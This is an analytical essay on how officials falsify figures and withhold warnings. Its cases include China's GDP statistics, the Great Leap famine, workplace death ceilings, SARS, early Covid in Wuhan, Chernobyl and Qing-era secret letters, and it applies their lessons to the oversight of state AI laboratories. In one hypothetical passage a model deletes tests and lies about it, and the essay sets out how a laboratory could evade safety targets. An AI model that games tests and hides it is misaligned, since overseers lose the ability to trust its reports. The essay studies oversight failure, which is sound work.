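*Data Manipulation through Patronage Networks* compares officially reported pollution with satellite observations and finds, by contrast, a stronger tendency to falsify in cities whose leaders are favored by a patron. Its theory is that the patron tacitly permits the false figures and protects the city's leader from anyone higher up.

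Both results could be right, because they may concern information reaching different people. A provincial leader with friends in a city may know the truth about the city and still help hide it from Beijing. In a state AI program, a ministry official who is close to the laboratory head might hear about a model's deceptions early and informally, but leave them out of the report to the national leader.

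### How much of the growth was real

Most of China's growth was real. The economy grew sixteen-fold between 1978 and 2008, according to Thornton. Even if the official growth rate had been 35% too high every year, the economy would still have grown about eightfold. Wallace, who has documented the false figures, writes in Good Authority that the good numbers were "often real".

An economic census in 2004 suggested that the growth rates the provinces had been reporting were about right on average. This may have been luck, because official statistics had missed part of the fast-growing service sector, and that omission offset the exaggeration.

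Career incentives lead officials to work harder as well as to falsify figures. Ni and Jiang's *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification* (2024), a study of 287 cities, finds that younger politicians, who have longer careers ahead of them, deliver higher real growth.

Checks can also reduce falsification while the targets remain in place. A 2009 reform used survey teams, already stationed in 40% of counties, to detect false statistics. *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation* (Nian, 2023) uses night lights to compare manipulation in those counties and the others before and after the reform. Manipulation fell by 5% of reported growth, or half a percentage point for a county that reported 10%. The effect was modest, but the teams checked figures by hand, and automated pollution monitors have since taken the same idea further.

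### The Great Leap Forward

False harvest reports have done far more damage than false growth rates. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise farm and industrial output rapidly, and local officials began competing to announce record harvests, which they called "sputniks". In June a commune in Henan reported a wheat harvest equivalent to 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September the record had reached 64 tonnes, and Guangdong had reported about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), a preliminary draft, is the source for these claims. It also lists 22 provinces that overstated their total grain harvest that year, by between 13% (Jilin) and 308% (Shandong).

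Beijing knew that the reports were inflated and corrected for it, but not by enough. The vice premier for agriculture, Tan Zhenlin, made an allowance for exaggeration and told Mao to expect 425 million tons of grain, and 375 million at the very worst. A later recalculation put the harvest at 200 million. (Unlike the ruler in Crawford and Sobel's theory, Mao's government did not know how biased its subordinates were.)

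The leaders now worried about having too much grain. They cut the area planted by about 10% in 1959 and exported 4.16 million tons, a record for the period. The famine killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961.

Fan and colleagues try to infer who knew about the famine from what each level of government did. Beijing decided how much grain to move out of each province. Provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to villages, and Beijing saw little of this. By 1959, provinces with worse famine were selling back more grain, so their officials evidently knew. Beijing did not start to favor the worst-hit provinces until 1961. In 1959 it received a few reports of shortages and told local officials to find solutions themselves. Several months later, those officials reported that the problem was under control, but it had become worse.

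Someone in each province usually had more accurate figures than the ones reported. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them later.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, put more of the blame on the rules for collecting grain. They calculate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass starvation. But the food was unevenly spread, and more people died in provinces that produced more grain per person. They argue that this happened because the state fixed each region's quota in advance, took proportionally more from productive regions, and could not adjust when harvests failed.

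Suppose the state means to leave everyone 250 kilograms of grain. It expects a fertile region to produce 400 kilograms per person and takes 150. It expects a poorer region to produce 300 and takes 50. If both harvests come in 20% short, the fertile region is left with 170 kilograms per person and the poorer one with 190, even though nobody has lied. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32–43% of the deaths. To avoid relying on false harvest reports, they reconstruct production from weather, soil conditions and other data that officials had little reason or opportunity to falsify.

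Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas had been flexible before. After the floods of 1954, Beijing cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent grain into the province. In every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960, procurement tended to fall where harvests fell. They conclude that Beijing failed to adjust the quotas in those two years because it did not know how bad the harvests were.

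The two explanations are compatible. If the state bases its quotas on past production, inflated reports make the quotas too high even before a harvest fails. Meng and colleagues also trace the inflexibility partly to poor communication within the government, which is an information problem too. Their estimate leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes. False reports could explain many of those, but nobody has a convincing figure. Beijing's official explanation conveniently blamed over-reporting by local leaders, which is a reason for some caution about attributing the famine to false reports. Fan and colleagues' evidence is also indirect, since a government that knew about the famine but cared more about feeding its cities might have moved grain in much the same way.

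The best-known study of ambition during the famine is now hard to rely on. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked just below them and had more to gain from promotion. Under alternates, excess grain procurement was about 3% higher, and roughly one more person per thousand died. *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung, 2014) found a difference three times as large among officials who ranked close to the dividing line. The American Political Science Review, which published the 2011 article, has since warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors may make the article's core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available.

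Newer evidence concerns officials' fear rather than their ambition. In 1957 and 1958 the party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them local officials. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025), a draft covering about 1,400 counties, finds that where the purge had been heavier, officials later exaggerated harvests more and took more grain from farmers, and more people starved. Other differences between counties could in principle explain this, so the paper also compares counties that Communist forces happened to occupy earlier or later in the civil war. Those occupied later had both heavier purges and more famine deaths.

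The purge does not seem to have changed who ran the counties, so it probably worked by frightening the officials who survived it. This fits the dam inspector's case, in which a ruler who becomes harsher about everything can get less honest reports. It also shows that frightened officials may act on their own false reports as well as hide bad news. These officials took grain from hungry people to match the harvests they had invented.

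### Death ceilings

The closest precedent for an AI safety target is a Chinese policy on accidental deaths. In the early 2000s, Chinese workers were well over ten times as likely to die on the job as Americans. In 2004, after several disasters and growing public pressure, China gave each province an annual limit on deaths, known as a "death ceiling".

The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied what happened next in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*. In an interview with the American Economic Association, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman explains that a province might have a limit of 1,300 deaths, and that its leaders would probably not be promoted if there were 1,301.

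Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012, and provinces generally stayed within their ceilings, so the policy appeared very successful. But many provinces' figures were suspiciously close to the ceiling. When Fisman and Wang divided each province's reported deaths by its ceiling, many results were exactly 1 or just below, and the number dropped sharply above 1.

Real safety work would not produce this pattern, because accidents are partly a matter of luck. Suppose a province has done enough to expect 1,300 deaths in a year. If each death is independent of the others, the actual total could easily be 50 higher or lower. The chance of between 1,291 and 1,300 deaths is about 11%, and so is the chance of between 1,301 and 1,310. If further safety work lowers the expected total to 1,250, those chances fall to about 5% and 3%. Better safety makes all the high totals less likely,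 but it does not create a sharp drop just above 1,300. Accidents often kill several people at once, which makes it even harder to hit a particular number through safety work.

The timing is also suspicious. Data through the third quarter of the year show no break at the ceiling. It appears only in the final totals, which are the ones that affect careers. Last-minute safety work might explain some totals a little below the limit. A province with 1,295 deaths in early December could, for example, close its coal mines until the new year. But such measures are unlikely to explain so many totals that match the limit exactly, since people also die in chemical plants and on building sites.

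Fisman does not claim that officials hid bodies. They could instead use whatever room the rules gave them in deciding what to count. Fisman compares them with the police in Chicago, who were under pressure to reduce homicides and reportedly reclassified some as natural deaths. A Chinese official might similarly decide that a builder who died in hospital three weeks after a fall had died of pneumonia. (That case is hypothetical.)

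The bunching does not show how much of the 45% fall was real. A province with 1,330 deaths and a limit of 1,300 has to reclassify only 30 deaths, or about 2%, to meet its limit. If every province did this, the figures would look very suspicious, but almost all of the fall would still be real.

But small adjustments can accumulate when the limit falls every year. A 45% fall over seven years is about 8% a year. If true deaths fell by 6% a year and officials reclassified enough deaths to make up the difference, the real fall would still be large, at 35%, but by 2012 officials would be leaving out about 15% of all deaths. The reported totals would bunch at the ceiling in the same way.

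### A laboratory with a safety target

Evidence about mines and building sites cannot establish what an AI laboratory would do, so everything in this part is inference. The conditions could be very similar, however. Suppose a ministry allows a state laboratory 20 serious incidents a year and requires its models to score at least 95% on a safety test. The laboratory's funding and its head's next post depend on both. The ministry has too few experts to repeat the tests or read the logs, so the laboratory reports on itself. (Some Chinese laboratories already publish safety-test results, so the ministry would not have to invent a measure.)

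By mid-December the laboratory has recorded 20 incidents, and an engineer reports that a model deleted a set of tests and lied about it. The team lead could call this a reliability fault, decide that it had the same cause as an incident in May and count the two as one, or leave the investigation open until January. Each decision might be reasonable, and a lazy or honest team lead might make it without thinking about the limit. Fisman remarks that if officials can adjust a measure as objective as deaths, other measures should be a much greater worry.

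The laboratory can also avoid recording incidents by not looking for them. This is the most important difference from the death ceilings, because a miner's family and employer will notice his death whether or not an official is counting. If a laboratory monitors half as much of what its models do, it will find roughly half as many incidents, and its report of what it found will be true. When the count falls from 20 to 10, the ministry cannot tell whether the models have improved or the monitoring has got worse. A limit of zero would probably be worst, because the first incident would then bring the same penalty as the twenty-first does here.

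A laboratory can also meet a target for test scores without altering any numbers. Suppose the target is 95%, the model's true pass rate is 94%, and each run of the test uses 400 new prompts. The model will score 95% or more on about 23% of runs by luck, so a laboratory that runs the test five times and submits the best result will meet the target about three times in four. Staff could also train the model on prompts like those in the test, which would raise the score but might do little for the model's behavior elsewhere.

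Martinez's finding about trade figures suggests that a leader should most distrust numbers that outsiders cannot check. If a laboratory publishes its model, outsiders can repeat a public safety test on it, so a large exaggeration of the results would be risky. Outsiders cannot check a count of incidents inside the laboratory, yet that count is where a leader would most expect to find early signs of losing control.

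A ruler could not easily detect falsification by the laboratory with the method Fisman and Wang used on the provinces. Bunching is visible only in a large set of results. China has about thirty provinces that each report every year, while a single national laboratory would report one total. A total of exactly 20 would be suspicious but not conclusive, because an honest laboratory that expected 20 incidents would report exactly 20 about 9% of the time. Several competing laboratories with many separate targets would be easier to check.

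The ministry should still set safety targets. Without them, the laboratory head would have targets only for computing power and model capability, and staff would concentrate on meeting those. Something similar happened in China, where growth targets mattered more than clean air for decades. Thornton notes that an attempt to correct this with a "green GDP" measure failed. The death ceilings did at least give provincial leaders a career reason to care about accidents, and many people are probably alive because of them. With a target for AI safety, a laboratory head might likewise fund better monitoring and delay a risky launch.

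The ministry could make the cut-off less sharp, so that the twenty-first incident was penalized no more than the twentieth. Staff would then have less reason to argue over that incident. But every incident would still count against the laboratory, so it would do better by looking for fewer of them. To change that, the ministry would have to reward the laboratory for finding incidents, and it would then probably receive many trivial reports.

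## Warnings that officials held back

Warnings that officials withheld are harder to study than false figures. Researchers can use satellite images of night lights to question a reported growth rate, but they rarely have a list of what officials knew and kept to themselves. They mostly rely on leaks and on inquiries after disasters.

### Complaints that never reached the province

In December 2014 someone leaked the emails of a propaganda department in south-central China. These departments also monitor public opinion, collecting complaints that citizens post online and reporting upward on what is making people angry. Pan and Chen analyzed the leaked emails in *Concealing Corruption* (2018), where they call the place J. Prefecture.

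The archive contained 643 monitoring reports. Pan and Chen found that the department had emailed some of them to the provincial propaganda department, with a subject line asking provincial leaders to inspect them, and had kept the rest for use within the prefecture. The reports from January to November 2014 listed 1,412 complaints, of which the department sent 590 to the province. Pan and Chen could therefore compare all the complaints the department recorded with those it passed on.

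The researchers read each complaint and recorded whether it accused officials of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or violence. They also looked up the careers of the prefecture's 14 top leaders. They counted a county as connected if at least two of these leaders had been born or had worked there, which was true of six of the 12 counties.

| Subject of the complaint | Complaints | Sent to the province |
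|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture itself | 78 | 17 (22%) |
| Wrongdoing in connected counties | 187 | 71 (38%) |
| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 (50%) |
| Everything else, such as pollution and schools | about 1,011 | about 434 (43%) |

(The article's text gives 31% for the first row, but its own counts work out at 22%.)

The department did report some scandals to the province, including one about a police chief in one county whose officers had allegedly tortured suspects into confessing. But it did not pass on a complaint that city management officers in another county had beaten citizens outside a building where officials were holding a provincial conference on social stability.

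The evidence that the prefecture protected itself is strong, but the evidence that it protected its leaders' old counties is weaker. If connections made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 38% and 50% would appear by chance about 3% of the time. In Pan and Chen's full statistical model, the result is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

### Innocent explanations

The department might have had good reasons for leaving complaints out. Pan and Chen tested four:

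- **The complaints were unimportant.** Complaints that affected more than one household were 46 percentage points less likely to go up, and the most positively worded complaints were 51 points more likely to go up than the most negative. An office that selected for importance would presumably do the reverse.
- **The complaints were unreliable.** Complaints based on personal experience were no more likely to reach the province than secondhand ones.
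- **The province would hear anyway.** Protests and formal petitions also come to the attention of the police and the petitions office. The department was not significantly more or less likely to report them.
- **The problem was the prefecture's to solve.** Complaints that needed the province's help were no more likely to go up.

After allowing for all of these, complaints about the prefecture's own wrongdoing were still about 21 points less likely to reach the province. However, some of the tests are weak. Only about 1% of complaints needed provincial help and 4% concerned protests, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. No one knows how many of the accusations were true, because checking them was not the department's job.

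Most of the complaints that the department left out were still on the internet. About 84% of all complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor, so provincial officials could have read them. Pan and Chen cite another team's estimate that finding the strikes mentioned in three years of posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, would take 2,080 hours, or about one person's working year. The province could have assigned someone to such work, but it apparently relied on the prefecture's summaries, which were accurate about the complaints they included.

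Leaving things out is also safer for officials than lying. The department's superiors scored it partly on how many complaints it collected and how regularly it reported, and it could do well on both while omitting the worst cases. A false number is proof of misconduct if an investigator finds it, but an official who left out a complaint can say that it seemed minor. Pan told Stanford News in *Stanford study offers a glimpse into shortcomings in China's anti-corruption drive* that "there is still someone writing a report", and that person can justify the choice of what to include in many ways.

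### How far one prefecture generalizes

This evidence comes from one department in one prefecture over eleven months and may not be typical. Pan and Chen expected to find concealment there because the prefecture's leaders had more to gain from promotion than their provincial superiors did. Of 54 other prefectures they sampled, 45 nominally had the same arrangement. The share was 20% by a stricter measure that counts only prefectures where a leader later won the promotion. The prefecture they studied was otherwise in the middle of the national range on economic measures.

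The archive also contains no records of phone calls or private conversations, so the province may have learned some of the missing news in other ways. But if the prefecture had thought the province knew, it would have had less reason to leave the news out.

The institutional arrangement probably generalizes better than the percentages. Throughout China, the propaganda officials who monitor a prefecture's leaders depend on those same leaders for their careers, not on the provincial propaganda department that receives their reports. A safety team inside a state AI laboratory would be in the same position if the laboratory head decided its members' promotions.

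This is mainly a case of the unsent warning, one of the four ways a warning can fail. The department had noticed and recorded every one of these complaints, and the failure occurred only in reporting from the prefecture to the province. The preference for positively worded complaints also made the overall picture look less serious.

### SARS, 2002–03

An epidemic is a closer parallel to a dangerous technology than corruption is, because it grows while people decide whether to report it. Reporting a corrupt official three months late may make little difference to the damage done.

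The first known patient with SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a then-new coronavirus, fell ill in Guangdong province on November 16, 2002. Yanzhong Huang (2004), in *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China*, writes that the health ministry in Beijing knew by January 20 that Guangdong had a dangerous new pneumonia. An expert team's report, marked "top secret", reached the provincial health bureau on January 27, but for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but many of their staff were away for the Lunar New Year.

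By law, an outbreak counted as a state secret until the ministry chose to announce it, so a doctor who warned the public risked prosecution. Guangdong officials held a press conference on February 11, after text messages about a "fatal flu" had spread widely. They reported 305 cases and five deaths and said the disease was under control. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangzhou checked into a Hong Kong hotel. Other guests caught the disease and carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

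By March the disease had reached Beijing, where the national legislature was holding its annual session. On April 3 the health minister said the city had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew of 60 patients in one military hospital alone. He wrote to two television stations, which did not broadcast his letter, and *Time* magazine published his account on April 8. Jiang also wrote that health officials had told hospital heads in March to keep quiet about SARS for the sake of the legislature's session. On April 20 the leadership dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and the city's official count rose from 37 cases to 339.

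Local officials deceiving the center was only part of the problem. Guangdong officials were slow and secretive, but the ministry learned of the disease three weeks before the public and did not announce it. In the capital, the ministry itself gave the false reassurance. It may not have had a complete count, because military hospitals did not answer to it or to the city.

The warning therefore reached the province late, and the ministry and the city then softened it. It is unclear when the Politburo understood how serious the epidemic was. If the top leaders learned its true scale in April, it may have been because of a retired surgeon and a foreign magazine. SARS killed 774 people worldwide before health authorities contained it that summer.

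### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

The early weeks of Covid-19 are better documented. The chronology below draws on reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin, official statements, and internal documents that the Associated Press (2020) describes in *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days*.

| Date | Inside the system | In public |
|---|---|---|
| December 27 | A laboratory tells a Wuhan hospital that a patient has a new coronavirus. Zhang Jixian, a doctor at another hospital, reports a cluster of unusual pneumonia. | Nothing |
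| December 30 | Wuhan's health commission alerts hospitals and forbids staff to release information without permission. | The notices leak. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warns former classmates in a private chat, and his messages spread. |
| December 31 | A team from the national health commission arrives. | Wuhan announces 27 cases and no clear evidence of spread between people. |
| January 3 | The national commission tells laboratories not to publish findings on the virus without approval. Police reprimand Li. | Wuhan reports 44 cases. |
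| January 5–17 | Local officials register no new cases with the national disease control center. | Wuhan repeats that it has found no clear evidence of spread between people. |
| January 7 | Xi Jinping gives instructions on the outbreak, by his own later account. | Nothing about the instructions |
| January 14 | The head of the national commission tells provincial officials that this is the most severe challenge since SARS. | A day later, health officials call the risk of sustained spread between people low. |
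| January 20 | Xi orders resolute action. | The government's leading expert confirms spread between people. |
| January 23 | | Wuhan locks down. |

Doctors acted quickly at first. Zhang reported the cluster within about a day of seeing the first patients, and the city's health commission knew by December 29 or 30. After SARS, China had built a disease-reporting system that let hospitals alert Beijing directly, but hospitals deferred to local officials instead of using it. The head of the national disease control center reportedly learned of the outbreak from the leaked notices.

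Local concealment was most damaging in the first half of January. Wuhan held its annual political meetings from January 6 to 10, and Hubei province held its own from January 11 to 17. During that time, hospitals were admitting more patients, and medical workers were catching the disease, which was strong evidence that it spread between people. Officials could keep the case count flat without falsifying anything, because their narrow definition of a case at first required a link to one seafood market. This excluded the patients who would have shown that the virus was spreading elsewhere in the city.

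The center was responsible for other delays. It restricted what laboratories could publish, and several had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before a team in Shanghai published it without permission on January 11. After the teleconference on January 14, the national authorities took six days to warn the public. The Associated Press estimates that more than 3,000 people caught the disease in that time.

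How far Wuhan misled Beijing remains disputed. The Chinese government maintains that it acted openly and quickly. Wuhan's mayor said on state television on January 27 that a local government could release such information only with authorization, which put some of the blame on the central government. Xi's account of the January 7 instructions was presumably meant to show that he had been in charge early on, but it also implies that he knew of the outbreak almost two weeks before he spoke about it publicly. Nobody outside the leadership knows how serious he had been told it was. Officials had good reason to be uncertain in the first days of January, when a handful of cases linked to the same market could have come from animals.

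*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Shengjie Lai and colleagues, 2020) estimates that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had taken the same measures a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had taken them three weeks earlier. These figures come from a model, but it is hard to dispute that time mattered a great deal when cases were doubling every few days.

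The warning from Wuhan reached the national authorities late and softened. The national health leadership had received and understood the bad news by January 14, so better upward reporting would not have shortened the further delay until January 20. A leader who hears promptly about a dangerous AI model could likewise decide to keep it secret.

### The reactor that sped up when it should have stopped

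Designers and scientists near the top understood the danger at Chernobyl, but the warning did not reach the people below them who needed it.

The fullest official account is the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. In it, an international safety group that advises the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, corrects its first report from 1986, which had relied on what Soviet experts told the group. INSAG-7 also reprints a 1991 investigation by a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator.

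A reactor runs on a chain reaction in which neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. Operators slow the reaction by lowering control rods that absorb neutrons. In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it.

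If an operator then pressed the emergency button, the graphite on the descending rod pushed water out of the bottom of the channel, which could speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core for the first few seconds. The absorbing part followed, but the rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in. The initial effect hardly mattered when enough other rods were already partly lowered, but when nearly all of them were raised, the shutdown system could briefly increase the reactor's power.

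The RBMK had a second flaw that made this one worse. Under some conditions, boiling in the core sped up the reaction, which caused more boiling.

On the night of April 26, 1986, operators were running an electrical test at very low power with almost all the control rods raised. At 1:23:40 they pressed the emergency button. Three seconds later, alarms showed power rising dangerously fast, and the reactor exploded within seconds. Nobody is certain what began the surge, but the IAEA considers the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor".

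### Leningrad, 1975

On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which had designed the reactor, set up a commission, which in May 1976 called for faster work on the reactor's safety problems. Scientists at the Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific adviser, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. According to the Soviet investigators, the commission's members understood that the design was to blame, but nobody told the people in charge of running the other RBMKs.

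Part of the lesson reached operators through new rules issued after the accident. They needed the chief engineer's permission to run the reactor if their reserve of control rods fell below 26, and had to shut it down below 15. (The reserve is a calculated measure of how much control the inserted rods provide, not a count of the rods.) But Nuclear Engineering International reports that staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought these limits were meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. They did not know that a low reserve could stop the emergency system from working.

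People break a rule more easily when they don't know the reason for it. The operators at Chernobyl had let the reserve fall to about eight by the time of the test. The plant's documents gave them reason to treat the limit as flexible, since one design document allowed up to three days below the normal minimum with the chief engineer's permission. The control room also had no continuous display of the reserve, and the computer that calculated it was 50 meters away and took 10 to 15 minutes.

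### Ignalina, 1983

Engineers observed the rod effect directly in late 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, which later exploded. On December 23 the Kurchatov Institute wrote that the effect could be dangerous when power was reduced, and that a closer analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations".

The reactor's design institute wrote to several organizations about the flaw on February 2, 1984, 26 months before the accident. The letter's mailing list, in a translation published by the website Forgotten Chernobyl, includes Viktor Bryukhanov, the director of the Chernobyl plant.

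The letter explains the mechanism correctly. It also calls the effect "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had already been made, and says nobody had ever seen it when all the rods went in together, because some were always partly lowered. It suggests that operators fully raise no more than 150 of the reactor's 211 rods, and mentions longer-term redesigns. A busy director could easily conclude that Moscow was already dealing with the problem.

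The IAEA found that the authorities in Moscow never imposed the proposed limit and that "apparently the matter was forgotten". The designers made no changes to the rods, and nobody revised the operating procedures or explained the danger to the operators.

### Why nobody told the operators

There is no sign of a single order to keep the operators in the dark. IAEA and the Soviet investigators describe several ordinary reasons:

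- Engineers widely believed that the dangerous combination of conditions would never occur. The designers knew about the flaw but had not calculated how bad its effects could be.
- One ministry had designed the reactor and another ran the plants, so a warning had to cross from one hierarchy to the other.
- Soviet rules required designers to list every way in which a reactor broke the safety standards and to get approval for each one. The RBMK's designers listed none. Since the reactor officially had no violations, nobody developed measures to compensate for them.
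- Until 1984 the state safety committee for nuclear power belonged to the ministry that had designed the reactor.
- Plants rewarded staff for producing electricity, and the fixes would have cost money.

Senior people also discouraged others from voicing doubts openly. In 1979 Nikolai Dollezhal, whose institute had designed the RBMK, publicly questioned building nuclear plants in densely populated areas. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* records Mikhail Gorbachev recalling in July 1986 that Dollezhal had then been gagged. If officials could silence the country's most senior reactor designer, an engineer at Ignalina would hardly have expected better treatment.

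Knowing about the flaw might not have saved the reactor. The IAEA still severely criticizes the operators for changing the test as they went along. But the Soviet investigators thought operators who understood the danger might have refused to rely on their own vigilance to keep the reactor from running away.

Several of the four failures occurred here. The design ministry did not send the Leningrad warning to the plants. The Ignalina warning was sent promptly but in softened form, and it went no further than its recipients. The investigators trace it to institutes, expert bodies and plant directors, and do not describe it reaching the Politburo before the accident. An AI program could fail in the same way if its researchers found a dangerous behavior and the teams using the model never heard about it.

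### After the explosion

The first news to reach the leadership was wrong about the reactor's condition. According to *From the Diary of Vitaly I. Vorotnikov*, Bryukhanov reported an explosion and a fire but said that the reactor was apparently undamaged, and a senior party official immediately informed Gorbachev of the accident.

Better information reached the country's leaders fairly quickly, partly because one expert wrote to them directly. Vladimir Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's group on RBMK safety, blamed the reactor's design in a letter to the institute's director on May 1, and he wrote to the leaders on May 9. On July 3 the government's commission described the rod flaw to the Politburo, although it considered the operators' mistakes the main cause. According to its report in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986*, RBMK stations had 381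 emergency shutdowns in the previous five-year plan, and the energy ministry's board had not discussed nuclear safety once since 1983.

In an exchange published by the National Security Archive, Yefim Slavsky, the head of the design ministry, still told Gorbachev that everything would be fine if people operated the RBMK reactor as prescribed. Valery Legasov, a Kurchatov Institute scientist, replied that the reactor fell short of both Soviet and international requirements.

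When Soviet experts presented the accident to the world in Vienna in August, they blamed the operators and did not mention the rod flaw, which the Politburo had heard about seven weeks earlier. As in Wuhan, the leadership kept information from outsiders after learning it. Soviet experts first acknowledged the flaw internationally in 1987. A man who helped write the regulator's later investigation told Nuclear Engineering International that he and his colleagues began to challenge the official account in 1989, partly because the safety upgrades to the other reactors made no sense if the operators had been the whole problem.

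### Warnings that worked

People study all three disasters because something went wrong, which weakens them as evidence. Suppose two governments each face 100 serious dangers, and every warning that reaches the leaders prevents a disaster. In one country 95 warnings get through, and in the other 50 do. Historians who study the disasters will find a blocked warning behind all five in the first country and all 50 in the second. They could not tell from any single inquiry which country it came from.

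Disaster inquiries are therefore good evidence of how warnings fail, but little evidence of how often they do. The leaked complaints are more useful for measuring frequency, because Pan and Chen could count both the complaints that officials reported to their superiors and the ones they held back.

Hindsight adds to the problem. The 1984 letter about the rods looks like an obvious alarm today, but the plant's director would have received it among many other notices about faults that never killed anyone. Democracies also lose warnings. In January 1986, three months before Chernobyl, engineers at a NASA contractor recommended against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather, and the officials who made the final decision never heard of it. (AI companies in democracies have also reported incidents late.)

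Some warnings do reach authoritarian leaders in time. In early 2013, doctors in Shanghai treated patients with severe, unexplained pneumonia. Samples went to the national disease control center, which identified a new bird flu, H7N9, by the end of March. China informed the World Health Organization and the public on March 31, less than six weeks after the first known patient in Shanghai fell ill. Shanghai and other cities closed their live poultry markets in April. *Effect of closure of live poultry markets* (Hongjie Yu and colleagues, 2014) estimates that the closures cut new infections in four cities by at least 97%. The same health system failed in Wuhan less than seven years later. However, H7N9 rarely spread between people, so a slower response would have done much less harm than it did with Covid.

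An older warning was even less certain. On February 4, 1975, after a day of small tremors, earthquake specialists in Liaoning province told provincial leaders to expect a larger one. The leaders alerted the area around Haicheng that morning, and some local officials moved people out of their homes. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck that evening, killing about 2,000 of the region's more than one million people. *Predicting the 1975 Haicheng Earthquake* (Wang et al., 2006) confirms that warnings saved many lives, but adds that evacuation was patchy and that building styles and the time of day also helped. The warning was partly luck, because most large earthquakes have no such obvious foreshocks. There was no general warning before the Tangshan earthquake a year and a half later, which killed about 242,000 people.

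China was no freer in 1975 than in 2003, so the type of government cannot explain why the Haicheng warning got through. One likely reason is that nobody could be blamed for an earthquake. Specialists could predict one without accusing a superior, and leaders could order people outdoors on a winter evening without admitting a mistake. The RBMK's flaw, by contrast, discredited a ministry, two famous institutes and a series of reactors. An AI model is also somebody's work, so a report that it deceives people would probably meet the same kind of resistance as the reactor warnings.

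## How rulers go around their own officials

Rulers usually know that their officials hold back bad news, and many have tried to get around those officials. A bypass channel gives the ruler information that hasn't passed through the officials it concerns. China's rulers have used secret letters, traveling inspectors, petitions, classified journalism and networks of sensors as bypass channels. Some have worked fairly well, but officials have found ways to interfere with most of them.

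### Letters in locked boxes

The Kangxi emperor, who ruled China until 1722, gave trusted servants small locked boxes for sending him reports. Only the emperor and the sender had keys. The emperor wrote his comments on the report in red ink and returned it in the same box. Ordinary reports went through a ministry and the cabinet, where his rivals could read them first.

His successor, the Yongzheng emperor, extended the privilege to the leading officials of each province and encouraged them to write about harvests, disasters and one another. A province usually had three officials senior enough to write freely. If one hid a flood, either of the others could win favor by reporting it, so in theory none could safely keep quiet.

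Miao, Noe and Yan (2024), in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing*, tested this theory against records of natural disasters. They used local histories and similar sources to collect 6,898 cases in which a county suffered a disaster between 1723 and 1909. They then searched 1.25 million secret letters for reports of these disasters. Officials had orders to send such reports, but the researchers found none for 3,775 of the cases, or 55%.

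Their explanation is that the officials in a province colluded. Suppose that two officials know about a flood. Each earns 1 if the emperor believes that nothing happened, and 0.5 if they both report it. If only one reports it, that official earns 0.7 and the other gets nothing. If both hide it and the emperor finds out anyway, neither gets anything. (These payoffs follow from an example in the paper.)

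Let η be the chance that the emperor learns of the flood from someone else. Hiding it together is then worth 1 − η to each official, and reporting it alone is worth 0.7. If the officials will never meet again, they will keep an agreement to hide it only when η is 30% or less. Both prefer a joint cover-up to joint honesty whenever η is below 50%, but when η is between 30% and 50%, each would report the flood if the other hid it.

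Officials who expect to keep working together are better able to sustain a cover-up, because an informer loses the partner's cooperation for the rest of their posting. If the informer's name leaks, future colleagues will refuse to cooperate too. In the paper's example, with only a 15% chance of a leak, cover-ups can survive at values of η up to 46% in the first half of a posting and 39% in the second. With a 50% chance, those limits rise to 50% and 45%.

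The letters fit this account. The chance that a disaster went unreported rose by 2.5 percentage points for each additional year until the officials' next assessment. It was 12 points higher when only two officials could have written, presumably because each could easily guess who had informed. The largest effect was in provinces where one of the emperor's confidants held a senior post, where concealment was 27 points more likely. The emperor probably expected his best information from those provinces, but a colleague who contradicted the confidant took a serious risk.

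Some informers risked their lives. Li Yuchang, a candidate for county magistrate, discovered that a disaster had been concealed and that higher officials had stolen relief money. Local officials murdered him before he could report what he had found.

A missing letter does not prove a conspiracy, since officials may have thought some disasters too small to mention, though Miao and colleagues find that this does not explain the main patterns. Officials did not send more letters on other subjects before an assessment, which suggests that they were not just writing more to look diligent. The study cannot show how much the emperors would have known without the boxes. They received reports of about 45% of the disasters, and some of those reports might otherwise have arrived late or not at all.

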